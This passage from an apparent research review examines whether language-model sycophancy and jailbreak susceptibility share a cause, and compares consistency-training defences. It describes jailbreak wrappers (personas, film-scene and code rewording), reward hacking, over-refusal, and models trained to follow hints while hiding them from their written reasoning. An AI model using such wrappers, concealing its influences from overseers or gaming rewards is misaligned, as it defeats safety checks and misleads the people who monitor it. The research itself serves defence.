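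### Correlated scores in eight Gemini variants

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses from eight variants of Google's Gemini models, spanning three generations. The 350 prompts fell into seven categories, including demands for praise, false claims backed by supposed expertise, and requests for help with unethical acts. Each variant answered the prompts with no added instructions and with two kinds of anti-sycophancy instruction. A judge model, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, rated each response from 1 to 5 on sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal, where higher scores are worse.

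Sycophancy and failure to refuse had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 across responses, on a scale where 1 means the two scores rank the responses in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. More sycophantic responses therefore tended to be more compliant, but the link was modest.

Some of that link may come from the method. The judge rated all three qualities at once, so a bad impression of one could have affected its ratings of the others. Three other judge models gave correlations of 0.23 to 0.41 on a sample of 1,200 responses, but they used the same rubric. Keough also pooled responses with and without the anti-sycophancy instructions, which reduced both sycophancy and compliance. Pooling them would create some correlation even if the two were unrelated under any one set of instructions.

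Human raters' sycophancy and refusal ratings correlated at 0.71, compared with 0.07 for the Gemini judge's ratings of the same 73 responses. The human raters were Keough, three members of Keough's family and one other person, so their ratings are weak evidence about the models. But they show that the correlation depends heavily on how sharply a rater distinguishes pleasing the user from failing to refuse.

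Few of the prompts resembled jailbreaks. In five of the seven categories, judges noted in 20% to 52% of ratings that the user hadn't asked for anything harmful. Most of the unethical requests were open requests for help with morally ambiguous acts. The audit also didn't include versions of its prompts without a wrapper, so it can't show how much a wrapper changed a response.

Without added instructions, the average sycophancy score was 3.27 for demands for praise and 1.72 for unethical requests. Models can evidently flatter users readily while refusing most unethical requests. This doesn't show that the two tendencies are unrelated, because the variants that flatter users most could still be the most likely to comply with unethical requests.

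Changes between Gemini generations are weak evidence that the two failures move together. Gemini 2.5 refused or challenged fewer demands for praise than Gemini 2.0 (79.9% against 90.0%) and slightly fewer unethical requests (93.1% against 95.7%). Gemini 3.0 improved on both measures. But with only three generations, two unrelated measures would both be worst in the same generation a third of the time.

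### Capability and small samples

General capability could produce a correlation across models even if the failures had separate causes. A partial correlation estimates how strongly x and y are related after removing what a third quantity, z, explains:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at −0.7 with capability. The partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.5 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.02. Capability would then account for nearly all of the original correlation.

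Real models partly fit this example on jailbreaks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that attacks generally succeeded less often against more capable models, although four early Llama models resisted better than their capability predicted. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that more capable small models were better at refusing direct harmful requests. However, the amount of text a model was trained on did not correlate significantly with its resistance to Crescendo, an attack that works up to a harmful request over several turns.

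Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two safety tests for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* One measured how well models recognised harmless behaviour, and the other how well they avoided carrying out harmful tasks. The scores correlated at −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but at +0.02 across 18. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from those 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

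By a standard approximation, a study needs about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and about 30 for a true correlation of 0.5. These numbers apply to independent models, so a study with many models from the same developer would need more.

Adjusting for capability doesn't always remove a correlation. The harmful-task test and a separate jailbreak test correlated at 0.72 across 19 models after Wang, Han and colleagues adjusted for scores on two knowledge exams, though the 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result gives a rough idea of how strongly two tests of similar behaviour can correlate.

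### The closest evidence across models

No adequate cross-model study of sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility seems to exist. An adequate study would need clean and wrapped prompts for both failures, dozens of models from many developers, a measure of capability, the same number of attempts for each model, and the same judge throughout. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks, and rankings of models could change just as easily.

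Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, come closest to testing whether the two failures move together. They used reinforcement learning to train 11 small open models that already had sycophancy and jailbreak scores from *Safetywashing*. Simulated users rated each model's replies, and some users rewarded harmful advice. In one setting, users asked about taking up a harmful habit such as smoking, and some of them wanted approval.

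Among the 11 models, those that had scored better on the sycophancy test learned to exploit the approval-seeking users much less (correlation −0.87). Jailbreak resistance had almost no correlation with this exploitation (+0.07), so the two tests measured different things. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that most safety tests don't predict which models will learn harmful behaviour in this way, and that sycophancy scores predict this only when the model has to infer what the user wants.

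These figures also limit how strongly the sycophancy and jailbreak scores could have correlated. A partial correlation has to lie between −1 and 1, so r_xy must lie within

r_xz × r_yz ± √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Correlations of −0.87 and 0.07 give a range of −0.55 to 0.43. A related outcome from the same setting, how much less a model discouraged the habit when the user wanted approval, correlated at −0.89 and −0.09 with the two scores, which gives a range of −0.37 to 0.53. The correlation between the two scores must fall within both ranges, so it lies between about −0.37 and 0.43. It could therefore be moderate among these 11 models, but not strong.

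The same calculation shows that the more capable models in this group were also more sycophantic, with a correlation of at least 0.57. So greater capability didn't reduce both failures here, unlike in the worked example. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so newer ones could differ.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. A language model played a user who held a false belief or a stereotype and argued for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often each tested model ended up asserting the user's view.

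| Model | False belief | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 20% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 90% | 44% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 88% | 62% |

The four commercial models ranked in the same order on both measures, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The two Olmo models, which saw only the ten most recent turns, did about equally badly on false beliefs but differed by 18 points on stereotypes. Resistance to a persistent user may therefore carry over from facts to prejudices in some models. However, both tests used the same kind of pressure, and endorsing a stereotype isn't the same as fulfilling a harmful request.

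For jailbreaks alone, there is good evidence that susceptibility is partly a stable trait of a model. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) collected responses from 82 models by 24 providers. They converted the responses to vectors, placed models that answered similarly near each other, and predicted each model's attack success rate from those of its neighbours. Prompts labelled harmless worked about as well as prompts from a typical harmful category. Helm and colleagues suggest that the method detects a "general behavioral posture".

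That posture could include a general sensitivity to what users say, but it could also reflect similarities in training or writing style. The harmless prompts came from a collection of attacks, so they may not represent ordinary conversation. Helm and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, but a study that measured it in the same 82 models would have a sample nearly large enough to detect a correlation of 0.3.

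Comparing two versions of one model would avoid many of these problems. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. These harms come from agreeing too readily and don't show that the model also became easier to jailbreak. Comparing jailbreak rates from just before and just after the update would be a useful test of whether it did, because the model's general capability probably changed little.

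### Agreeing often and being easily swayed

A cross-model study of sycophancy would also have to decide whether to measure how often a model agrees with users regardless of what they say, or how much a cue increases its agreement. The claim that both failures are a sensitivity to added text is about the second measure.

Huang and colleagues measured both aspects on nine open models. They wrote eight versions of each situation: one neutral, one asking for an independent judgement, and six with an added line expressing confidence, distress, a wish for reassurance or something similar. They labelled each response as sycophantic or not. A model's sensitivity on one situation is the share of the 28 pairs of responses with different labels. If two of the eight responses were sycophantic, 2 × 6 = 12 pairs would differ, for a score of 12 / 28, or about 0.43.

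Baseline sycophancy and sensitivity to framing often diverged. On requests for personal advice, Llama 3.1 8B was sycophantic in 67% of responses to the neutral version but had a sensitivity of only 0.12. On unsupported statements about people, Llama 3.2 3B was sycophantic in 50% of neutral cases and had a sensitivity of 0.23. Huang and colleagues conclude that the two are distinct.

Some of this difference is arithmetic. A model that always agrees has a sensitivity of zero, because no cue can make it agree more. The comparison also mixes models with datasets, and Huang and colleagues give no correlation across models. Still, a study that correlated only baseline sycophancy with ASR could miss a real link between the effects of cues.

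The sensitivity score isn't ideal for such a study either, because it rises by the same amount whether a cue makes a model more or less sycophantic. It would be better to measure how much a cue increases sycophancy. For instance, in one of Huang and colleagues' checks, asking for reassurance increased agreement with unsupported statements by 22 percentage points. The equivalent for jailbreaks is the rate of compliance with wrapped requests minus the rate for clean ones.

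### Identical training, different jailbreaks

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports an experiment on whether the same jailbreaks work on models trained in the same way, as one might expect if jailbreak susceptibility is a stable trait. For each of 25 collections of pretraining data, the researchers took three base models with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same data but with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, changing only the order of the safety training examples. This produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

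Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers calculated how often each prompt avoided a refusal and correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from using only 20 samples per prompt. The average correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for two from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for two trained on different data. Repeating a run with the same seed didn't reproduce its weaknesses, because small differences in the hardware's calculations lowered the correlation to 0.844.

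The same one of 91 attack templates was the most effective on both models in 67% of model pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. Much of the agreement between runs arises because some templates work well on nearly every model, and some requests are hard for nearly every model to refuse. After the researchers removed these average effects, the difference in agreement between pairs that shared a run and pairs that shared only the data grew from 0.21 to 0.53 on the prompts where they could estimate the effects.

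The data mattered more for how often a model broke, accounting for 49% of the variation in the average rate. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These estimates have wide intervals. A stable susceptibility could therefore be an overall tendency for wrappers to succeed, with chance in training determining many of the specific wrappers that work.

This would fit a shared component that determines how much weight a model gives the user's words. Such a component could raise average sycophancy and average jailbreak success together without linking any particular opinion to any particular jailbreak wrapper. But if a researcher finds that one sycophancy cue and one wrapper rely on the same part of a model, that link may be an accident of a single pretraining run, so the researcher would need to look for it in other runs.

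Random variation between training runs also makes correlations across training recipes harder to detect. A model's average rate typically differed by 3.4 points from the average for models trained on the same data, and the averages for different datasets varied by about as much (a standard deviation of 3.5 points). With one model per recipe, only about half the observed variation would reflect the recipe. A true correlation of 0.5 with another trait would then appear as about 0.35 (0.5 × √0.5), even if researchers measured the other trait perfectly.

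The researchers didn't measure sycophancy, but the 150 models would be a good place to look for a link with it. They are all the same size and had the same safety training, so capability should vary less than in a mixed group, and the weights are public. A study would need easy questions, because models this small get many exam questions wrong even without a misleading suggestion. It would also need a better judge of jailbreaks, since the average non-refusal rate was 53% according to the main judge but about 28% after a check against human labels.

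### When sycophancy appears in training

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints across five families of open models, from base model to release. They preceded each exam question with a sentence suggesting an answer, and varied who made the suggestion and how firmly. Every base model was already sensitive to the source. For example, a professor's suggestion shifted its answers more than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, the base models and their released versions agreed on which sentence had more influence in 196 of 200 cases.

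One of the sentences said only that an option was on the list. This gives no reason to choose that option, yet it moved models towards it at least half as much as the professor's claim did. Every base model showed the effect, so pretraining alone can make a model respond to irrelevant text. This is the best evidence here for a general sensitivity that could come before both failures, although it concerns only multiple-choice answers.

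Giving in to an objection followed a different pattern. When the user doubted a correct answer without offering a reason or an alternative, most base models abandoned it no more than 20% of the time, except on questions where they had been unsure. Released models generally abandoned more than half of their least certain correct answers and 6% to 52% of their most certain ones. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave in most after SFT, and preference training then reduced this, while OLMo 2 gave in more after every stage.

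*Don't Blame The Preferences* measures three kinds of sycophancy in three fully documented training pipelines. The rebuttal test measures how often a model gives up a correct answer as a user's arguments escalate. The opinion test measures how often it agrees with the user's stated views, where 50% would be neutral. The social test measures excessive validation and similar habits in personal advice.

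| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
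| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase after SFT, nearly 12 points on Olmo 3's opinion test, came from the reinforcement learning that followed preference training.

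The high rebuttal scores for base models seem to contradict Yao and colleagues' results. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3, appears in both studies, which allows a direct comparison. It gave up 59% of its correct answers in the rebuttal test, but at most 20% in Yao and colleagues' study when the user only expressed doubt. The rebuttals included arguments and citations, which could explain the difference. When the user in Yao and colleagues' study named another answer, the model switched about half the time.

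The wording doesn't explain as easily why SFT made this model give in more often in one study and less often in the other. It is therefore unclear whether SFT makes models more likely to yield to pressure in general or only to certain kinds of objection.

Preference data can still be harmful even though sycophancy appears early, as Blank and colleagues showed by swapping Olmo 3's preference labels. *Don't Blame The Preferences* also acknowledges that many of the SFT examples came from other models that had already been through preference training. Human preferences could therefore have influenced the SFT stage indirectly.

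### Jailbreaks and the case for a shared origin

Jailbreak susceptibility can't appear before a model learns to refuse, because a jailbreak works by overcoming a refusal. Suppose a base model complies with 90% of harmful requests with or without a jailbreak wrapper, so the wrapper has no effect. After safety training, the model complies with 5% of unwrapped requests and 40% of wrapped ones. It is much safer than before, but the wrapper now raises compliance by 35 percentage points.

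Similarly, a model can give in to an objection only if it plays the assistant's role in a conversation and has an answer to defend. Both failures could therefore first appear during SFT simply because that is when the model learns the behaviour that later fails. That they appear at the same stage is weak evidence of a shared origin.

Pretraining influences both failures, but this isn't strong evidence of a shared mechanism either, because pretraining shapes almost everything a language model does. Models learn to defer to claims during pretraining, and in the 150-model experiment, the pretraining data and pretraining run combined accounted for about 80% of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded. That share is high partly because every model in the main experiment received the same safety examples, which limited how much difference post-training could make.

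The case for one shared origin is weak for now, partly because sycophancy itself doesn't seem to have a single origin. In the most plausible version, deference to a claim in the prompt and susceptibility to jailbreaks that supply a false credential or purpose could both come from how pretraining teaches models to use what they read. Jailbreaks that hide a request in code would need another explanation.

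The preference stage is a more demanding test because it raised sycophancy, as measured by the rebuttal scores, in Olmo 3 but lowered it in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3. If the preference data controls both failures, jailbreak susceptibility should move in the same directions. Olmo 3's unsafe answers did increase at this stage, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of wrappers. A fall in susceptibility in the other two models would be more convincing, especially if their compliance with clean requests stayed the same.

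Researchers could also test base models by putting examples of refusals in the prompt, so that they refuse direct requests without any safety training. If the base models most affected by the mere mention of an answer were also the easiest to jailbreak, the two failures might have a common origin in pretraining. This would be difficult in practice. Tang and colleagues used a similar technique to make the Olmo 3 base model act as an assistant, and it often gave repetitive replies that didn't engage with the user. Such replies could be mistaken for resistance to pressure.

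## What the evidence implies for defences

How much a single defence can reduce both sycophancy and jailbreaks depends on what the two failures have in common.

| What the failures share | What developers should do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A component | Monitor or repair that component, using examples of either failure | One bypass defeats both protections |
| An origin | Change the responsible training data, then test both failures after every later stage | Later training brings back one failure but not the other |
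| Only a description | Use one training method with separate examples and separate tests | Developers mistake success on one failure for success on both |
| No cause | Add defences aimed at each cause | Higher cost, and the defences may interfere with each other |

One detector could monitor a shared component for both failures, and developers could replace many of the harmful requests in the training data with exam questions that contain wrong hints, which are easy to write and mark. But the component would also be a single point of failure. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If both detectors monitor the same component, they could miss nearly the same 10%. With an open model, a user could also disable the protections against both failures with one edit to the weights, much as removing the refusal direction disables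 refusal.

If sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility share an origin, the best time to address them is before training. Preference data that rewards agreement is the obvious candidate for that origin, because swapping its labels nearly eliminated one form of sycophancy in Olmo 3. Correcting the data wouldn't help models already trained on it, which might still need separate training against each failure.

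The last two rows of the table are compatible, since one method can work on failures with unrelated causes. A developer could use consistency training against both sycophancy and jailbreaks and still need other defences, such as safety examples written in code or identity checks for users who claim a profession, against particular jailbreaks.

Current evidence best supports the third row. Consistency training has reduced sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility when researchers trained on each one, but nobody has clearly shown that training on one reduces the other. Wrongly assuming a shared component is also the more serious mistake, because a developer may then release a model that is still easy to jailbreak, whereas wrongly assuming separate causes leads to collecting more data than necessary.

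### When consistency makes a model worse

Consistency training copies a model's existing behaviour from one setting to another, so it can spread bad behaviour too. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and showed one of four failures:

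- reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad advice leads to harmful behaviour elsewhere
- reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews
- sycophancy.

To produce sycophancy, researchers fine-tuned models on about 20 greatest common divisor problems, including examples in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer. The models then also confirmed wrong answers 78% of the time on average.

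Two of the seven methods, BCT and ACT, pair clean and wrapped prompts. The other five take a single prompt, generate one or more answers, select, score or revise them, and fine-tune the model on the result. For example, one method picks the most confident of three answers, and another asks the model to improve its own draft. If the prompt contains a user's mistake, the mistake is still in the prompt when the model writes its training answer.

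| Failure | Runs that improved, all seven methods | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Misleading pattern | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani think training for consistency affects sycophancy and reward hacking differently because sycophancy is more stable. Agreeing with the user is one simple strategy that produces similar answers every time, so the training reinforces it. Reward hacking takes many forms, so the training tends to disrupt it. To support this explanation, they compared training answers written by an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model. The two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares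 two models rather than repeated answers from one.

Africa and Mani also worked out when selecting answers by score should make a failure worse. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, picking the highest-scoring one increases the failure, and picking from more candidates increases it further. In most tests, though, an answer's score had little to do with whether it was bad, so they attribute most of the effects to a general shift in the kind of answers the model trains on.

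Sycophancy doesn't fit that conclusion neatly. As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on a single answer to each prompt, built from the most likely word at each step, with no selection or revision. Sycophancy barely changed (−0.7 points), while four of the five methods without pairs raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. So selecting or revising answers seems to matter for sycophancy, but they leave the full causal explanation open.

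The increases under ACT and BCT are harder to explain, because Irpan and colleagues found that both methods reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to their models, which were already sycophantic and so gave bad answers to copy, whereas Irpan's usually answered clean prompts well. This is a sensible warning in general, but it doesn't fit their own example, where the clean prompt just asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no user's answer to agree with.

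Damage from training may be a better explanation. Models trained with ACT and BCT averaged 28% and 26% on the MMLU exam, where guessing scores 25%, compared with about 52% for the other methods. These models may fail to correct a user's arithmetic because they can't do it themselves. Damage may also explain the large falls in reward hacking under ACT and BCT, since a badly damaged model may be unable to cheat.

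Other results suggest that consistency training is safer when the model already behaves well. In Africa and Mani's comparison of Llama 3.1 8B versions, the five methods without pairs raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base model but left it almost unchanged (−0.2) in the chat version. Gautam and colleagues tested BCT on models that behaved well by default but gave misaligned responses 29% to 40% of the time when a particular instruction was present. Training on about 200 of each model's own default responses brought that rate close to zero.

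A developer should therefore check the clean answers before training on them. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy first, then testing for new problems after consistency training, especially if the model's size has changed. In their 70-billion-parameter models, the methods without pairs increased reward hacking by an average of 23 points, and none of the ten runs reduced it.

Refusals need retesting as well. Across nearly 500 runs, the average score for harmful compliance on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training. (One passage in the appendix treats a higher score as safer, but the main text and a figure caption both treat it as worse.)

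### Following a hint without mentioning it

BCT could also teach a model to follow a user's suggestion without mentioning it. Its target answers come from clean prompts, so they never mention the cue, and training on them discourages the model from mentioning it. That would be a problem for developers who read a model's written reasoning to find out what influenced an answer.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, by Sohaib Imran and colleagues, tested for this in Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. The researchers used BCT to train both models on questions accompanied by an argument for a wrong option, then tested them on much harder questions with that cue or one of five others. They counted how often the response mentioned the cue when adding it had switched the model's answer to the suggested one. Both models did so much less often after BCT, for the trained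 cue and on average for the other five. Copies trained in the same way but only on clean prompts mentioned cues about as often as before, so fine-tuning in general wasn't responsible for the drop.

Their remedy, rate matching consistency training (RMCT), rewards only the final choice. For each question, the model writes 128 responses to the clean prompt and 128 to the wrapped one. Let p_clean and p_wrapped be the shares that pick the suggested wrong option. Each wrapped response then earns

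reward = −(p_wrapped − p_clean) × (T − p_wrapped)

where T is 1 if that response picks the suggested option and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the rates are 40% on the wrapped prompt and 5% on the clean one. A response that picks the suggested option earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that picks something else earns −0.35 × −0.40 = +0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes the suggested option less likely until the two rates match. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

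BCT reduced the trained cue's influence more than RMCT did. On the five other cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but RMCT did better with gpt-oss-20b, where BCT produced no significant average reduction. RMCT also largely preserved mentions of the cue, except that gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue less often after RMCT.

Chance could explain some of the apparent concealment. The researchers compared one response to each version of a question, and the models got at least three quarters of these questions wrong, so some answers would have switched by chance. If BCT removes many of the switches that the cue caused, chance switches make up more of the remainder, and responses that switched by chance are less likely to mention the cue. But RMCT reduced the cues' influence on Llama by a similar amount without significantly reducing mentions of any of the five other cues, so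 chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

RMCT needed 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but it had to generate 64 × 2 × 128 = 16,384 responses. Imran and colleagues haven't tested it on jailbreaks. It could suit jailbreaks in one respect, because it doesn't need a wrapped prompt that contains the clean one word for word. For example, a developer could match the refusal rate on a phishing request to the rate on the same request rewritten as a film scene.

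The choice of target rate would matter a great deal, because RMCT can pull the compliance rates for all versions of a prompt towards their average. If a model complied with 2% of direct requests and 40% of wrapped ones, the average would be 21%, and training towards it would make the model comply with more direct requests. Using the lowest rate as the target would avoid this.

### Training answers or internal states

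Gautam and colleagues propose training the model's outputs, as BCT does, when a failure develops over a whole response or conversation. When a wrapper around an otherwise unchanged prompt causes the failure, they propose training the model to match its internal states with and without the wrapper, as ACT, MLPCT and AttCT do. They put both multiple-choice sycophancy and jailbreak wrappers in the second category.

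The reasoning is clearest for the group's frustration test. The clean prompt contains only the original question, so most of the later conversation has no clean counterpart. A method that matches activations has few clean activations to use as targets, and all three internal methods made frustration worse. BCT avoids the problem by training directly on a calm reply.

The rule also fits the group's results on multiple-choice sycophancy, but the jailbreak results don't fit it consistently. AttCT helped some models, but BCT beat ACT in Irpan and colleagues' tests, so developers should try both kinds of method against jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues also tried mixing methods and applying them in sequence, but neither worked.

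### Telling the model to challenge false premises

A system prompt can reduce sycophancy and takes far less work than retraining. In the audit of eight Gemini variants, Keough tested a short prompt that instructed the model to put truth ahead of agreement and to challenge false premises. The average sycophancy score fell from 2.21 to 1.16, where 1 is the best possible. For demands for praise, the hardest category, it fell from 3.27 to 1.28. A longer prompt that set out steps for checking facts and choosing a stance lowered the average only to 1.42.

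The short instruction also raised the share of unethical requests that the models refused or redirected from 84.9% to 100%. This is encouraging, but none of the seven prompt categories consisted of harmful requests in jailbreak wrappers, so it isn't evidence about jailbreaks. There is also little reason to expect the instruction to help against many jailbreaks, because a request for, say, a phishing script in a film scene contains no false premise to challenge.

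Keough's prompts were all adversarial, so the audit can't show whether the instruction made the models refuse harmless requests or contradict users who were right. The benefit also may not carry over to other models, since Genadi and colleagues tried a truthfulness instruction on two models and it helped only one.

### Accepting correct corrections

A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on most sycophancy tests, but it also rejects valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) measured this problem on 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. A simulated user then offered the right answer but expressed uncertainty about it. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy examples accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which uses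 reinforcement learning to train their reasoning, accepted 65% to 80%.

Part of the problem may lie in how models process pressure and evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that giving in to unsupported pressure and accepting real evidence rely on overlapping neurons and attention heads, to a degree that varies with the model and task. Attempts to reduce giving in often made models less responsive to real evidence too. Steering with a direction adjusted to separate the two behaviours brought only modest improvement.

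Tests that cut replies short could also make a defence look more harmful than it is. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when a model can't finish its reasoning, sycophancy and self-correction look like a single tendency to change answers, and suppressing one suppresses the other. When the model has enough room to reason, the two are distinguishable, and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

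### Four scores for every intervention

After any change meant to reduce either failure, developers should measure four things:

1. **Sycophancy:** the biased reasoning rate, measured with several kinds of cue.
2. **Jailbreaks:** how often the model complies with wrapped harmful requests, compared with direct ones. The test should include personas, rewording and code, with the same number of attempts before and after the change.
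3. **Over-refusal:** how often the model refuses harmless requests, including harmless role-play and questions from people who mention their profession.
4. **Corrections:** how often the model accepts the right answer from a user after getting a question wrong, with room for a full reply.

Tests should also vary where the added text appears, because a defence can help with one placement and do harm with another. Gautam and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B facts about harmful figures such as Hitler, which can lead a model to adopt those figures' views. After BCT against frustration, the model's average alignment score (out of 100, higher is better) rose from 53 to 63 when the facts came before the question, but fell from 78 to 48 when the facts came after it.

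In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model on exam questions where the user is always wrong and on jailbreaks where the right response is always to refuse.

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned after a wrong suggestion | 30% | 8% |
| Wrapped harmful requests fulfilled | 40% | 6% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4% | 22% |
| Correct corrections accepted | 80% | 36% |

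The model looks much safer on the first two scores. Suppose, though, that users question 100 of its answers, half of them right and half wrong, and offer the right answer whenever the model was wrong. Before training, the model ends up with 50 × 0.70 + 50 × 0.80 = 75 correct answers. After training, it ends up with 50 × 0.92 + 50 × 0.36 = 64, so it is less accurate in these exchanges even though it is less sycophantic. The training improves accuracy only if users are wrong in more than two thirds of the exchanges, because the model gains an average of 0.22 correct answers per exchange with a mistaken user and loses 0.44 per exchange with a correct one.

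The refusals involve a similar trade-off. If the model receives 1,000 harmless requests and 10 wrapped harmful ones, it now refuses 180 more harmless requests and fulfils 3.4 fewer harmful ones. That is about 53 extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented, which could be worthwhile if the harmful requests concern biological weapons and excessive if they concern mild insults.

The developer should next add harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrappers to the training data, along with questions where the user is right. A model trained on that mixture can no longer do well by rejecting every suggestion and refusing every unusual request.
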